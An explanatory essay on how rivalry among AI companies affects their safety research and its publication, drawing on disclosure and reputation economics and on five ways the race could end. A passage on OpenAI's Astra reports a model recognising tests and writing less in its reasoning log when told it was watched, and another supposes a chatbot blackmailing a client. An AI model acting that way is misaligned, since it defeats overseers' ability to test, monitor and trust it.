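# Does Competition Make AI Companies Do and Publish Safety Research, and What Would Happen if the Race Ended?

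## The claim and the ways a race could end

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They also do safety research, which is work to find, measure or reduce the harm that AI systems can do, and they publish part of it, mostly without being legally required to. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Whether a slowdown would help depends partly on how competition affects safety work now, and people who know the industry well hold opposite views on that.

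Competition becomes a race when arriving first brings a large reward. In AI, most people think of that reward as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. If a company believes that whoever builds AGI first will get most of its value, it has a reason to hurry that an ordinary software firm doesn't.

### Two causal chains

The argument that rivalry helps safety is that outsiders can compare companies that sell similar products, and some prefer the one that looks safer. Visible safety work therefore brings in money, staff or goodwill, so companies do the work and make sure that people see it. Without rivals, outsiders would have nothing to compare, and a company would lose much of its reason to publish. Anthropic has long made a similar argument, which it calls a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety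 practice and its rivals copy it because they look careless by comparison. Economists have a stricter version for publishing, called unravelling, in which good firms disclose first and outsiders then infer that the firms that stay silent are worse.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a simpler version in a post on 15 September 2026 that rejected the calls for a slowdown. He wrote that people will reject an AI agent that ignores their instructions, which gives companies a "strong natural incentive" to improve alignment (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what people want of it. *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, in Hindustan Times, quotes him as saying that a company that neglects alignment "will fall behind". As evidence, he cited Meta's decision to hold back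 its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait.

The claim is partly right, because a good deal of safety research is also product research. The commentary *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* points out that the major companies already spend enormous sums on testing and monitoring how models behave, and on research that makes them work better with people. A company would pay for that work even if it cared only about sales. But customers reward only what they can notice, and an agent that does exactly what its user asks can still do great harm to other people if the user is a criminal. Zuckerberg's argument is also about doing safety work and hardly addresses publishing it. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he supports independent evaluators, but an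 evaluator can report to the company in private. The account of the Muse delay comes from Meta itself, and it describes a company slowing down during the race without showing that the race was the cause.

The opposing argument also starts from several rivals. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that each week a company holds back, a competitor can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. So the company trims its testing and keeps to itself any finding that a rival could use. Even if all the companies preferred a slower race, none would slow down first. In a July 2026 open letter, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies likewise said that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration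 of AI research.

The political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago and Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University have modeled this chain mathematically. In their model, as more firms enter, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety, and the probability of a harmful outcome rises. The result depends on the premise, described in the UChicago News article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that resources a firm uses to move faster are not available for safety. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects that premise. He told a conference in September 2026 that speed against safety is "a false choice" and that companies should pause when they find a product unsafe and otherwise run as fast as they can. Much of the disagreement is about how much safety work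 is like making a product reliable and how much is like waiting for test results. Huang has a point about the first kind of work, but his argument is weaker for the second.

The companies' own policies give the second chain some support. Early in 2026 Anthropic narrowed its pledge to delay models that could do catastrophic harm. The pledge now holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted by Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Rodriguez reports that since 2025 OpenAI's policy has similarly allowed it to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Both clauses openly make a company's caution depend on what its rivals do, though neither proves that a company has cut a test to keep up.

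Some objections to a slowdown do not rely on the first chain and would stand even if competition did nothing for safety research. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued against slowing AI since at least *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), where he wrote that a pause would politicise AI development, damage American national security, drive away talent and achieve very little. He also asked what proof would allow work to resume. By March 2026 he was focusing on the arms race between countries. According to the summary of his column in The Free Press, governments may want to brake, but "our enemies won't".

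### Research, publication and care

Both chains tend to treat three outcomes as one, though each can occur without the others. The first is safety research, whether or not anyone outside the company sees it. The second is safety publication, which means making the findings public in papers, test results or the reports that accompany a new model. The third is care in development, meaning the time, testing and restraint that a company applies before it trains or releases a system. A company could do excellent research and keep it secret, or hold back a dangerous model for a year without telling anyone why.

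OpenAI's release of its model Astra in September 2026 shows that safety research can be done and published without stopping a release. In Rodriguez's account, OpenAI had found that Astra was extremely good at hacking and had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. The researchers who tested the model then found that it could tell it was being tested about half the time, so good behaviour in a test proved little. They also examined its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning before an answer. When they told Astra that someone was reading the log, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company had accepted an expensive pause in training but showed little restraint in releasing the model.

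Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Their count appears in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. The count is hard to interpret because competition was fierce in 2025 and regulators were also becoming more active, and either could have prompted the frameworks. Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. More encouragingly, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took action, adding safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could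 not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

### Where the pressure comes from

Customers, recruits, investors, regulators, courts and the press can push a company towards safety work, but some of them can do so only if the company has rivals.

Customers need a rival most. They can always stop using a product, but with one supplier the alternative is to do without. A dispute early in 2026 gives an idea of how customers behave when they have a choice, and they behaved in both ways at once. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Meanwhile, Axios reports, the public sent Claude to the top of Apple's download charts. The large customer punished restraint and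 a great many small ones rewarded it. (What they rewarded was a refusal over how the military might use the models. It is a guess that they would do the same for a well-run safety test.)

Like customers, researchers who dislike how a company behaves have more power if they can go to a rival. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had done research on training models at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Moving between them evidently did not satisfy him, because he wrote that neither was acting responsibly in a post reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026). Researchers can also quit in public, as Coxon did, and that puts pressure on a company even if it has no rivals.

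Investors can push a company toward caution, because they may want it to avoid disasters, or toward haste, because they want their money back. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blogger's essay in favour of pacing, attributes the haste of the two leading companies to market competition and to their need to pay off debts and justify their valuations. If only one company survived, the competition would end, but a survivor with large debts would still have creditors pressing for repayment.

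Courts and regulators can act even if there is only one AI company. Someone harmed by an AI system can sue a monopolist. Zuckerberg listed legal liability among the incentives for safety, so part of his case against a slowdown would still hold if the race ended. Regulators do benefit from having several companies to compare, because an official who sees one company run a test can ask why another does not. Journalists can likewise cover an accident at any company, but rivals give them comparisons and sometimes accusations. Amodei said in September 2026 that "it's very tempting to attack your competitor and say these guys are unsafe," but he urged companies to examine their own records instead.

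### Five endings

A race can end in at least five ways, and the pressures that remain depend on how it ends. In two of them, the rivals still exist afterwards.

1. One firm remains. Its competitors fail, sell out or fall hopelessly behind. The think tank RAND has found some features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, in the market for the large models on which other AI products rest, as Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. OpenAI's charter even contains a deliberate route to this ending. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and to help it, though Felstead points out that the charter gives no measurable test of when that duty begins. With one firm left, customers and recruits lose their comparison, while courts, regulators and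 reporters keep their powers. Zuckerberg opposes this ending outright. AI development should not rest in the hands of a single company, he said, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

2. Firms agree voluntarily to slow down. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said that he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established", a remark that Sloan (2026) quotes in *Pacing consensus*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also exploring a joint standards body, Hindustan Times reports. In this ending the rivals stay in business. They go on selling the models they have, and customers can go on comparing them, so the first chain may keep working while the pressure behind the second one eases. There are two difficulties. An agreement among competitors to hold back a product looks very much like a restriction of output,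 and Felstead warns that American antitrust law may treat it as one. The other difficulty is motive. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, grants that the leading companies may be sincere about pacing and adds that the extra time would also be strategically useful to them.

3. A common rule binds every competing company. Amodei prefers this to a voluntary pact, because a rule also covers the companies that are unwilling to cooperate. Comparison survives here as well, and regulators may learn more than they do now. One critic, in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, calls the plan a gift to established firms, since only companies with deep pockets could carry the burden of heavy regulation. If he is right, a common rule could drift towards the first ending. An American rule would also leave Chinese companies free to go on, which is Cowen's complaint.

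4. A public project takes over. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that AI companies would become, in effect, part of a national security project led by the government. Cowen opposes nationalisation on the ground that it would cost the United States the technological race, and his case rests on organisational capacity more than on ideology, according to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026). A project of this sort would have no paying customers to please and no shareholders. It might take great care. It would probably publish little, since governments seldom print what they learn about the weaknesses of their own strategic technology.

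5. The money runs out. The major companies are spending billions against revenue that has yet to appear, and in August 2026 Cowen thought it "not crazy" that one or more of them might go bankrupt. He did not expect this to stop AI, because the foundation on which companies build the models would continue to exist and to grow. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* considers a deeper collapse, in which today's language models turn out not to lead to AGI. The companies that had promised it would lose their reputations, and people would dismiss talk of its dangers as puffery. There would also be more time to prepare. Nobody in this ending has chosen to be careful. Development slows because the funds have gone, and the safety teams drew their salaries from the same funds.

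## Why a firm would publish or withhold safety findings

A company that has tested its own AI system knows more about the system's dangers than its customers do. If no law requires the company to share what it knows, anything it reveals is voluntary disclosure. Since around 1980, economists have studied when sellers choose to disclose. They first concluded that, under certain conditions, a seller reveals everything, including results that make its product look poor, whether or not it has competitors.

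### How unravelling works

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the mechanism with boxes of apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, but buyers know only that it holds between 0 and 100. The seller may not lie, but he may say nothing or be vague. If he says there are at least six, a buyer can work out that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Buyers assume the worst that a statement allows, so the seller does best to give the true number.

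The same thing happens when many firms of differing quality face one audience. If all of them are silent, outsiders treat each one as average, so the above-average firms disclose their quality to correct that impression. This lowers the average of the firms still silent, so the better ones among those disclose too, and so on down to the worst. Smith's short proof, in the Stanford lecture slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that outsiders value every silent firm at the silent group's average, and the best firm in the group is worth more than that, so it always has a reason to disclose.

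The strict version of the argument that rivalry makes companies publish also applies to a company without rivals. Grossman found it fairly obvious that a good seller with competitors will disclose to distinguish itself from bad ones. He was more interested in the single seller, because buyers know least about new products, and a new product often has only one maker for a while. That maker also discloses everything, because buyers are suspicious of sellers who withhold information. If AI companies' customers were as suspicious as Grossman's apple buyers, the last surviving company would go on publishing.

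Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman conceals is unfavourable. Milgrom also describes an outcome in which the buyer decides in advance to ignore all reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. He sets it aside as unnatural because a sensible buyer would not ignore precise information. This is less clear for AI, because plenty of customers probably never open a system card, the technical document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks.

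Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports his most favourable facts, up to that limit, and the buyer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one he heard. A company deciding which test results to put at the front of a system card is in roughly the salesman's position. A reader who reasons like Milgrom's buyer wouldn't be fooled, but would learn very little about the worst results, which matter most for safety.

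Both models also need claims that outsiders can check easily. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has made real contributions to the study of ulcers. He might have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain them. He could instead say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but that is very hard to verify. "Our model is safe" is hard to verify in the same way. For products like this, Grossman suggests a warranty. If poor products break down more often than good ones, buyers can infer that a seller who offers less than a full warranty has a poor product. That works for a car, but no AI company could pay for the worst accidents that people fear, so its warranty against them would be worth little.

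### Proprietary cost

In practice firms withhold a good deal. One explanation, modelled by Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983), is that disclosure is costly. The cost may be the price of an audit, but for safety findings the important part is proprietary cost, which is what a firm loses when rivals use the information it discloses. (*Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* counts as proprietary any information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows.) This cost stops unravelling partway. A firm whose findings are slightly better than those of the silent group would gain too little from disclosing them to cover the cost, so it stays silent too, and outsiders can no longer treat silence as proof that a firm has the worst findings.

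Some invented numbers show how this could play out in AI. Let a firm's safety quality, x, lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each point of quality that a firm discloses adds k to its revenue, and disclosing costs c. A firm that publishes gets kx − c. A silent firm gets k times the average quality of silent firms. If every firm below some cut-off T is silent, that average is T/2, and a firm exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

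kT − c = kT/2, so T = 2c/k.

Firms below 2c/k stay silent and firms above it publish. Suppose that during the race k is 1 and c is 30, which puts the cutoff at 60. If every firm starts out silent, the average is 50, and only firms above 80 gain by publishing. Once they publish, the average of the remaining firms drops to 40, so firms above 70 publish too. The cutoff then falls to 65, then to 62.5, and keeps approaching 60.

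Now suppose the race ends. The cost c falls to 5, because rivals are gone or have less use for what a company reveals. The reward k also falls, because customers have less choice. Whether the company publishes depends on how far k falls.

| Situation | k | c | Cut-off (2c/k) | Share of firms that publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the race | 1 | 30 | 60 | 40% |
| Race over, outsiders still care a fair amount | 0.4 | 5 | 25 | 75% |
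| Race over, outsiders hardly react | 0.1 | 5 | 100 | None |

How much firms publish depends only on the ratio of c to k. Here c fell to a sixth of its old value, so firms publish more if k stays above a sixth of its old value and less if it falls below that. Rivalry raises k because customers can switch to a competitor, and it raises c because the competitor can copy what it reads. The theory therefore can't settle whether ending the race would increase or reduce publication without measurements of k and c for AI companies, and both are hard to observe.

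Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, point out that the classical models study either a firm's private information or what it would lose by disclosing, while holding the other fixed. In their model, the firms with the most private information, which therefore face the most suspicion, also have the most to lose by disclosing. The paper is not about rivalry in AI, but an AI company with a large research lead would be a fair example of the problem.

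How far c falls also depends on how the race ends. Smith thinks proprietary costs are probably negligible for a firm with a secure monopoly, such as a drug maker whose successful research gives it exclusive control of a market. An insecure monopolist has more to lose from disclosure, because good news about the market may attract newcomers. In a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, which Smith summarises, a firm discloses everything if a newcomer will probably enter anyway, but may keep quiet if the newcomer's decision depends on what the firm discloses. The last AI company might keep guarding its findings as long as it could imagine a well-funded challenger. If the companies only slow down, by agreement or under a common rule, they remain rivals, so k and c should both stay closer to their levels during the race.

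In these models, a firm that could commit itself before seeing its results would promise never to disclose them, as Smith notes. Outsiders' estimates are right on average, so disclosure moves revenue from some firms to others without adding to the total, and the firms as a group lose what they spend on it. In the invented race, four firms in ten pay 30 each to disclose, an average cost of 12 per firm. Companies negotiating a slowdown would have the same reason to agree not to disclose, even though the public would be better off if others could use the findings.

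### When outsiders cannot tell what a firm knows

Managers also withhold information that rivals could not use, and Dye (1985) tried to explain why in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In the best-known version of his explanation, outsiders don't know whether a manager has any information. A firm that has never run a test cannot prove that it has nothing to report, so a firm with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never tested. Outsiders who assumed the worst about every silent firm would be wrong about many of them.

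Suppose that disclosure has no cost and that one firm in ten has no test results. On the same scale of 0 to 100, firms that do have results then hide any score below about 24. If half the firms have none, the cut-off rises to about 41. The cut-off does not depend on the reward k, so these firms would publish no more bad results if customers cared twice as much about safety. They would publish more if customers knew which firms had results.

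When one AI company publishes a test, outsiders know to ask its rivals for their scores. In *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, Dye and Sridharan (1995) describe how Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans and other banks followed with their own announcements. After Chambers Development, a waste company, wrote off some of its disposal costs, other waste companies did the same. Dye and Sridharan interpret these disclosures as attempts to influence what investors thought the firms were worth. A sole AI company would not face this pressure from competitors, but a regulator who orders a test, or an outside evaluator known to have run one, also shows outsiders that there is a result to ask for.

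### Research is different from a product's score

In all of these models, the firm either already has the information or fails to get it by chance, whereas an AI company decides whether to run the tests that would produce it. If outsiders punish a company for hiding a bad result but not for skipping the test, the company has a commercial reason to skip it. Pressure to publish could then reduce safety research, unless customers or regulators also insist on the tests.

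Much safety research also applies to AI systems in general, so rivals can use it. Smith suggests that the most important condition in this part of the theory is whether good news for a firm is good or bad for its competitors. When it is bad for them or doesn't affect them, investors and the product market both reward the firm for disclosing, and unravelling occurs. When it is good for them, the firm tends to withhold it. A strong test score for a company's own model takes customers away from rivals, so the company should want to publish it. A training method that makes any model less likely to deceive its users would help rivals as much as the company that found it. By this reasoning, competition leads firms to publish scores but withhold methods, which is unfortunate because a method can make the next system safer rather than just describe the last one.

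That prediction deserves some caution, because small changes in assumptions reverse the results when economists model competitors' reactions in detail. In Smith's account of a 1993 paper by Darrough, firms that are uncertain about their costs commit to full disclosure if they compete by choosing how much to produce, and to no disclosure if they compete on price. When firms are uncertain about demand, the opposite holds. AI companies compete on price, computing capacity and quality at once, and nobody has shown which version of the model fits them.

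Publishing safety research can also benefit a company in ways that have little to do with sales. Many researchers want to publish under their own names, and a company that forbids it may lose them to one that doesn't. If only one company were left, that pressure would weaken, though universities and other industries would still want some of the same people. Publishing can shape rules too, because officials who need a safety test quickly may adopt one that a company has already described. A monopolist has at least as much reason to do this as a company with rivals, since any rule on advanced AI would apply to its products. It would presumably describe the tests it does well on, like the salesman in Milgrom's model.

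Firms publish more bad news than the standard models predict. Smith's possible explanations include wanting a reputation for being forthcoming and fearing lawsuits over news that comes out late. A company without rivals could have both motives.

### Reasons to share and reasons to hoard

Companies may also publish safety findings to protect the whole industry's reputation. According to one argument from an online forum, a company gains when a rival's model is weak but loses when a rival's model does harm. If OpenAI's ChatGPT can't solve a client's problem, Anthropic can easily show that Claude solves it, and the client switches. If ChatGPT blackmails a client, Anthropic will struggle to show that Claude is any safer, because such failures are rare, and the client may give up on AI. If this argument is right, we would expect companies to share their safety findings and guard the findings that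 make models more capable. We would also expect them to spend too little on safety, because each company pays the full cost of its research while competitors get part of the benefit.

One objection is that safety research mostly improves a model's judgment about which requests to refuse. Customers can compare refusals in minutes, so this work would help sell products like any other improvement, and companies would have no special reason to share it. A commenter on the same forum replied that this picture is about a year out of date. The objection seems right about everyday refusals but is weaker for rare and serious failures, where a customer would need a very large number of trials to tell two models apart.

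Even where the argument holds, it gives a company a reason to share safety findings with its rivals but hardly any reason to publish them. The companies can already share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up in 2023. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement there to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. According to the 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, public details of the agreement do not suggest that it covers methods for making dangerous capabilities safer.

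If only one company survived, the industry's reputation would be that company's reputation. It would get all the commercial benefit of its safety research, so it would have more reason to do it, but it would have no other company to warn. On this argument, the end of the race could lead to more safety research but less sharing of the findings.

The 2025 essay takes the opposite view of how competition affects sharing. It calls withholding important safety findings for commercial reasons "safety hoarding." Its author is confident, from several insiders' accounts, that the leading companies keep some safety research internal, but is much less sure why. The author suspects that most of this research goes unpublished for lack of time or because the results are too minor to write up. The essay then lists commercial motives that may explain the rest, some of which depend on having rivals much more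 than others.

Some reasons to withhold safety findings clearly come from competition. A company may want corporate customers to see it as the only safe supplier. It may have found a way to stop reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task its trainers intended, and not want competitors to use it to make their products more useful. A safety finding may also be a way to make models more capable. The essay cites a study of self-driving car firms in which interviewees also treated safety knowledge as a competitive edge. These motives would largely disappear if only one company were left and it had no challenger in sight. Under a voluntary slowdown they would remain, and the last might grow, since a way to improve a model without a larger training run is more useful when nobody may do a larger run.

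Regulation can give a company another reason to withhold safety methods. A company that expects stricter rules can keep its methods secret until the rules take effect, then take customers from rivals that are slower to comply. A monopolist has no rivals, so it lacks this motive. For competing companies, a common rule that demanded high safety standards would strengthen the motive, because they would have to comply to sell anything, and rivals that lacked a necessary method could be shut out of the market. A government that wanted a common rule to spread safety methods would probably have to include a requirement to share them.

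The motive to avoid embarrassment depends much less on competition. The essay describes a company that discovers a good safety technique, finds it too expensive to use, and keeps it secret so that nobody asks why its products lack it. A company may also prefer not to publish a problem it cannot yet solve, particularly one that bears on human extinction. A monopolist would have the same motives, and its secret would be safer because no competitor would be likely to find and publish the same problem. With or without rivals, a company might also hold a finding back until the public cares more about safety and will give it more credit.

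Withholding some findings is sensible regardless of competition. Instructions for getting past a released model's safeguards would help criminals, and an early result that turns out to be wrong could make people slower to believe the next warning. The essay also mentions a worry that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI might learn to misbehave. Other findings go unpublished for lack of time, which a slower race would ease. Researchers rushing to prepare one model after another for release have little time to write papers. Many findings stay unpublished for this reason, and a few months without a release deadline might do more to get them published than any change in commercial incentives.

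Hoarding safety findings might have some benefits, according to the essay. If companies cannot borrow each other's safety work, each must build its own team, and a team that develops a method itself may apply it better. This also uses people and money that could have gone into making models more capable. An industry that hoards could therefore do more safety research in total than one that shares, though much of it would be duplicated. A single surviving company would avoid that duplication, but no second team would have a comparable model and be able to notice its researchers' mistakes.

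## Models in which accidents cost firms money and customers

When a travel agency's chatbot gives wrong advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may have to compensate the customer and may lose their business. Economists have long asked whether such losses are enough to make firms sell good products. Zuckerberg's argument that a company which neglects alignment will fall behind depends on the answer. Economists' models treat safety as an aspect of quality that buyers cannot fully judge before they buy. The models also assume that the firm that causes an accident bears the losses, which would not be true of a disaster that harmed the whole industry.

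### The marginal buyer

A monopolist has some reason to improve its product, because customers pay more for a better one. But Spence (1975) argues in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* that prices do not show how much quality is worth to inframarginal buyers, who would still buy if the price rose a little. The monopolist pays attention to the marginal buyer, who would leave if the price rose, because that buyer limits what it can charge.

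Suppose an AI company has 100 customers and no costs. Eighty are hobbyists who will pay up to 20 each, and the other twenty are hospitals that will pay up to 40. A safety improvement would cost the company 10 per customer and is worth 2 to a hobbyist and 50 to a hospital. Without it, the company charges everyone 20 and earns 2,000. With it, the company could charge at most 22 and keep the hobbyists, which would earn 1,200. If it sold only to the hospitals, it could charge 90 and earn 1,600. The company therefore leaves the improvement out, although its customers together value it at 1,160 and providing it to all of them would cost 1,000.

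A competitor could solve this problem by selling the hospitals a safer product for 60. The monopolist could also sell them a separate, safer version, but that is harder when the safety work goes into training a model that everyone uses. If the marginal buyers cared more about safety than the other buyers, the monopolist could spend too much on it. A regulator trying to correct either mistake would need to know how much the average customer values safety, which Spence calls a difficult question.

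### Why reputation needs profits

A firm with many competitors may still promise high quality and deliver something cheaper. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers would prevent this. They assumed that no court enforces the promise and that buyers share information perfectly, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all its future sales of high-quality goods.

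Under perfect competition, the threat of losing future sales is not enough to keep firms honest. The price just covers the cost of making a good product, including a normal return, so a firm that cheats makes a quick gain and loses only sales that would have earned it nothing extra. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality, so nobody makes anything better. Klein and Leffler found that buyers must pay a premium, a kind of "protection money", large enough that a firm would lose more by forfeiting it than it could gain by cheating.

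Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, gives a formula for the lowest price that keeps firms honest:

p* = c_H + ((1 − δ)/δ) × (s_max/s_avg) × (c_H − c_L)

Here c_H and c_L are the costs of making a good product and a poor one, and δ is today's value of a unit of profit earned next period. The ratio s_max/s_avg is the largest market share the firm might have in one period divided by its average share. It matters because a firm has the most to gain from cheating its customers when it has unusually many of them. Suppose a good product costs 10, a poor one costs 6, and the firm's share never changes. If δ is 0.9, the firm needs a price of about 10.44. If δ is 0.5, perhaps because the firm thinks a new technology has an even chance of wiping out its business next period, it needs a price of 14.

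A race with a finish line makes this worse. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows which period is a firm's last, no price premium can stop it from cutting quality in that period, because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers will therefore pay only for low quality in the last period. That leaves the firm with nothing to protect in the period before, and so on back to the start. The premium can still work if the end date is uncertain. An AI company that expects AGI soon, and expects to depend much less on today's customers afterwards, has weaker reasons to protect its reputation with them, though it may still need their money to reach AGI.

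The premium need not leave firms with excess profits, because new firms enter and compete by spending on things they cannot resell, such as advertising or a brand. A firm loses the value of that spending if its customers leave, so Klein and Leffler treat it as a kind of collateral. Training runs could serve the same purpose for an AI company, which can resell its chips but cannot recover the money it spent training a model that nobody trusts. Collateral works only if buyers notice when they have been cheated, which is hard when failures are rare.

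### When competition for customers removes the premium

Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers would distrust a firm that charged less than the price needed to keep it honest. Kranton argued that rational buyers might trust it. A firm saves the same amount by making a poor product whatever it charges today, so its reason to stay honest comes from the profits it expects later. It can therefore cut its price for one period, still have good reason to make a good product, and take customers from its rivals. Its rivals can do the same, so the premium over cost cannot last.

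This happens only if the price cut wins enough lasting business to outweigh the profit the firm gives up, and does not increase the ratio of the firm's largest possible market share to its average one. If both conditions hold and firms do not punish one another for cutting prices, there is no stable outcome in which rational firms always make good products. If the new customers would soon leave, the firm has nothing to gain from the price cut and the premium can survive. A company that offers cheap access to an AI model in the hope of keeping users for years is doing what undermines quality in Kranton's model.

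Kranton concludes that associations which restrict competition may protect quality. Medieval guilds inspected their members' goods, and German butchers' guilds banned worm-eaten meat from sausages, but guilds also limited entry and forbade work after nightfall. An agreement to slow AI development could also protect quality if it preserved profits that companies would lose by being careless, although the guilds also punished members who sold bad goods. Kranton found only a small body of evidence on competition and quality. It includes Rose's 1990 study of American airlines, which found that more profitable carriers had better safety records, particularly among small carriers.

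Other economists disagree about whether competition undermines reputation. In Hörner's *Reputation and Competition*, competition gives disappointed customers an alternative, and the threat of losing them makes good firms work hard. Because quality depends partly on luck, some good firms still lose their customers and go out of business. Dana and Fong (2011) find that high quality can survive in markets with a few firms. By contrast, *Competition, Reputation and Cheating* (2009) describes a market in which dishonest firms enter, fool even rational buyers and leave when found out. In that market, average quality tends to start lower when the products are close substitutes.

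Concern for reputation should motivate safety most when a few profitable firms compete for customers who can leave. A monopolist has plenty of profit to lose, but its customers have nowhere else to go, and firms in very intense competition have little profit to lose when customers leave. Whether ending the AI race would help therefore depends partly on whether AI companies now expect healthy profits or are losing them to competition.

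### Client firms and their supplier

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies some of this reasoning to AI. One provider supplies a language model to two or more competing client firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The AI lowers the clients' costs but sometimes gives unqualified advice or abusive replies, and the clients are fined or lose reputation as a result. Both the provider and the clients can reduce these accidents by paying for safety training.

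The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. The provider bargains separately with each client over the fee for using the AI.
3. Each client decides how much to invest in further safety training.
4. The clients choose how much to sell, which determines their prices.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last stage. A client's cost per unit sold, before fees, is

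a + b/n^β,

where n is the amount of safety training data behind its version of the AI. The cost with perfect training is a, while b measures how much accidents cost when there is little training, and β how quickly more data reduces that cost. If β is 0.5, a client needs four times as much data to halve the avoidable accident cost. Because each further example helps less, every client has a target level of data beyond which more is not worth buying.

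The provider's data counts towards that target at a discount because it is less relevant to each client's business. N examples from the provider are worth N^ρ of the client's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the client's. The client buys only what it still needs to reach its target, so clients invest less when the provider invests more, but the total never falls.

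Tsoy found that competing clients generally set higher safety targets than would maximise the industry's profit. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Taking those customers raises the client's profit but only moves profit around within the industry. If the clients acted as one, they would ignore the customers they take from one another and invest less in safety. With m clients whose products have similarity γ, on a scale from 0 to 1, a competing client's gain from a small cut in its costs is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times the industry's gain. For five clients and a similarity of 0.5, it is about 2.3 times as large.

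In Tsoy's comparison, the firms coordinate their safety investments and fees, but the clients still compete over how much they sell. A full merger would also end that competition. The paper does not analyze a merger, but its assumptions about demand and costs are enough to calculate the result. The table gives the safety target for each product when γ and β are both 0.5, scaled so that each of two competing clients has a target of 100.

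| Number of clients | Clients compete | Firms coordinate safety and fees only | Clients merge and keep every product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 83 | 85 |
| 5 | 78 | 44 | 53 |
| 10 | 58 | 23 | 36 |

A merger lowers the safety target in every row, but by less than coordination alone does, because a merged owner can stop lower costs from leading to extra sales that push prices down. The drop after a merger is the model's clearest support for the view that ending competition would weaken safety work.

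But each competing client invests less as the number of clients grows, because it sells less and so gains less from cheaper production. If rivals fail and their products disappear, the survivors sell more and have a stronger reason to invest. Tsoy assumes at least two clients, but extending the formula to one client with one product gives a target of 111. A market with one owner could therefore be safer or less safe than a competitive one, depending on whether the owner bought its rivals' products or those products disappeared when the rivals failed.

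Making the products more alike discourages safety investment by reducing the clients' profits, but it also encourages investment by making customers easier to take from a rival. With two clients, safety investment falls until similarity reaches about 0.67 and rises after that.

Competing clients can invest more than the industry would like and still invest too little. Tsoy also calculates the target that would maximise the combined gains of firms and buyers, leaving out the direct harm that accidents do to buyers. Two competing clients always fall short of this target, and five exceed it only if their similarity is above about 0.59. An appendix adds the harm to buyers, which usually strengthens the case for investing more. Including this harm can weaken the case when many accidents are unavoidable, because a safer and cheaper product sells more and so causes more of the accidents that training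 cannot prevent.

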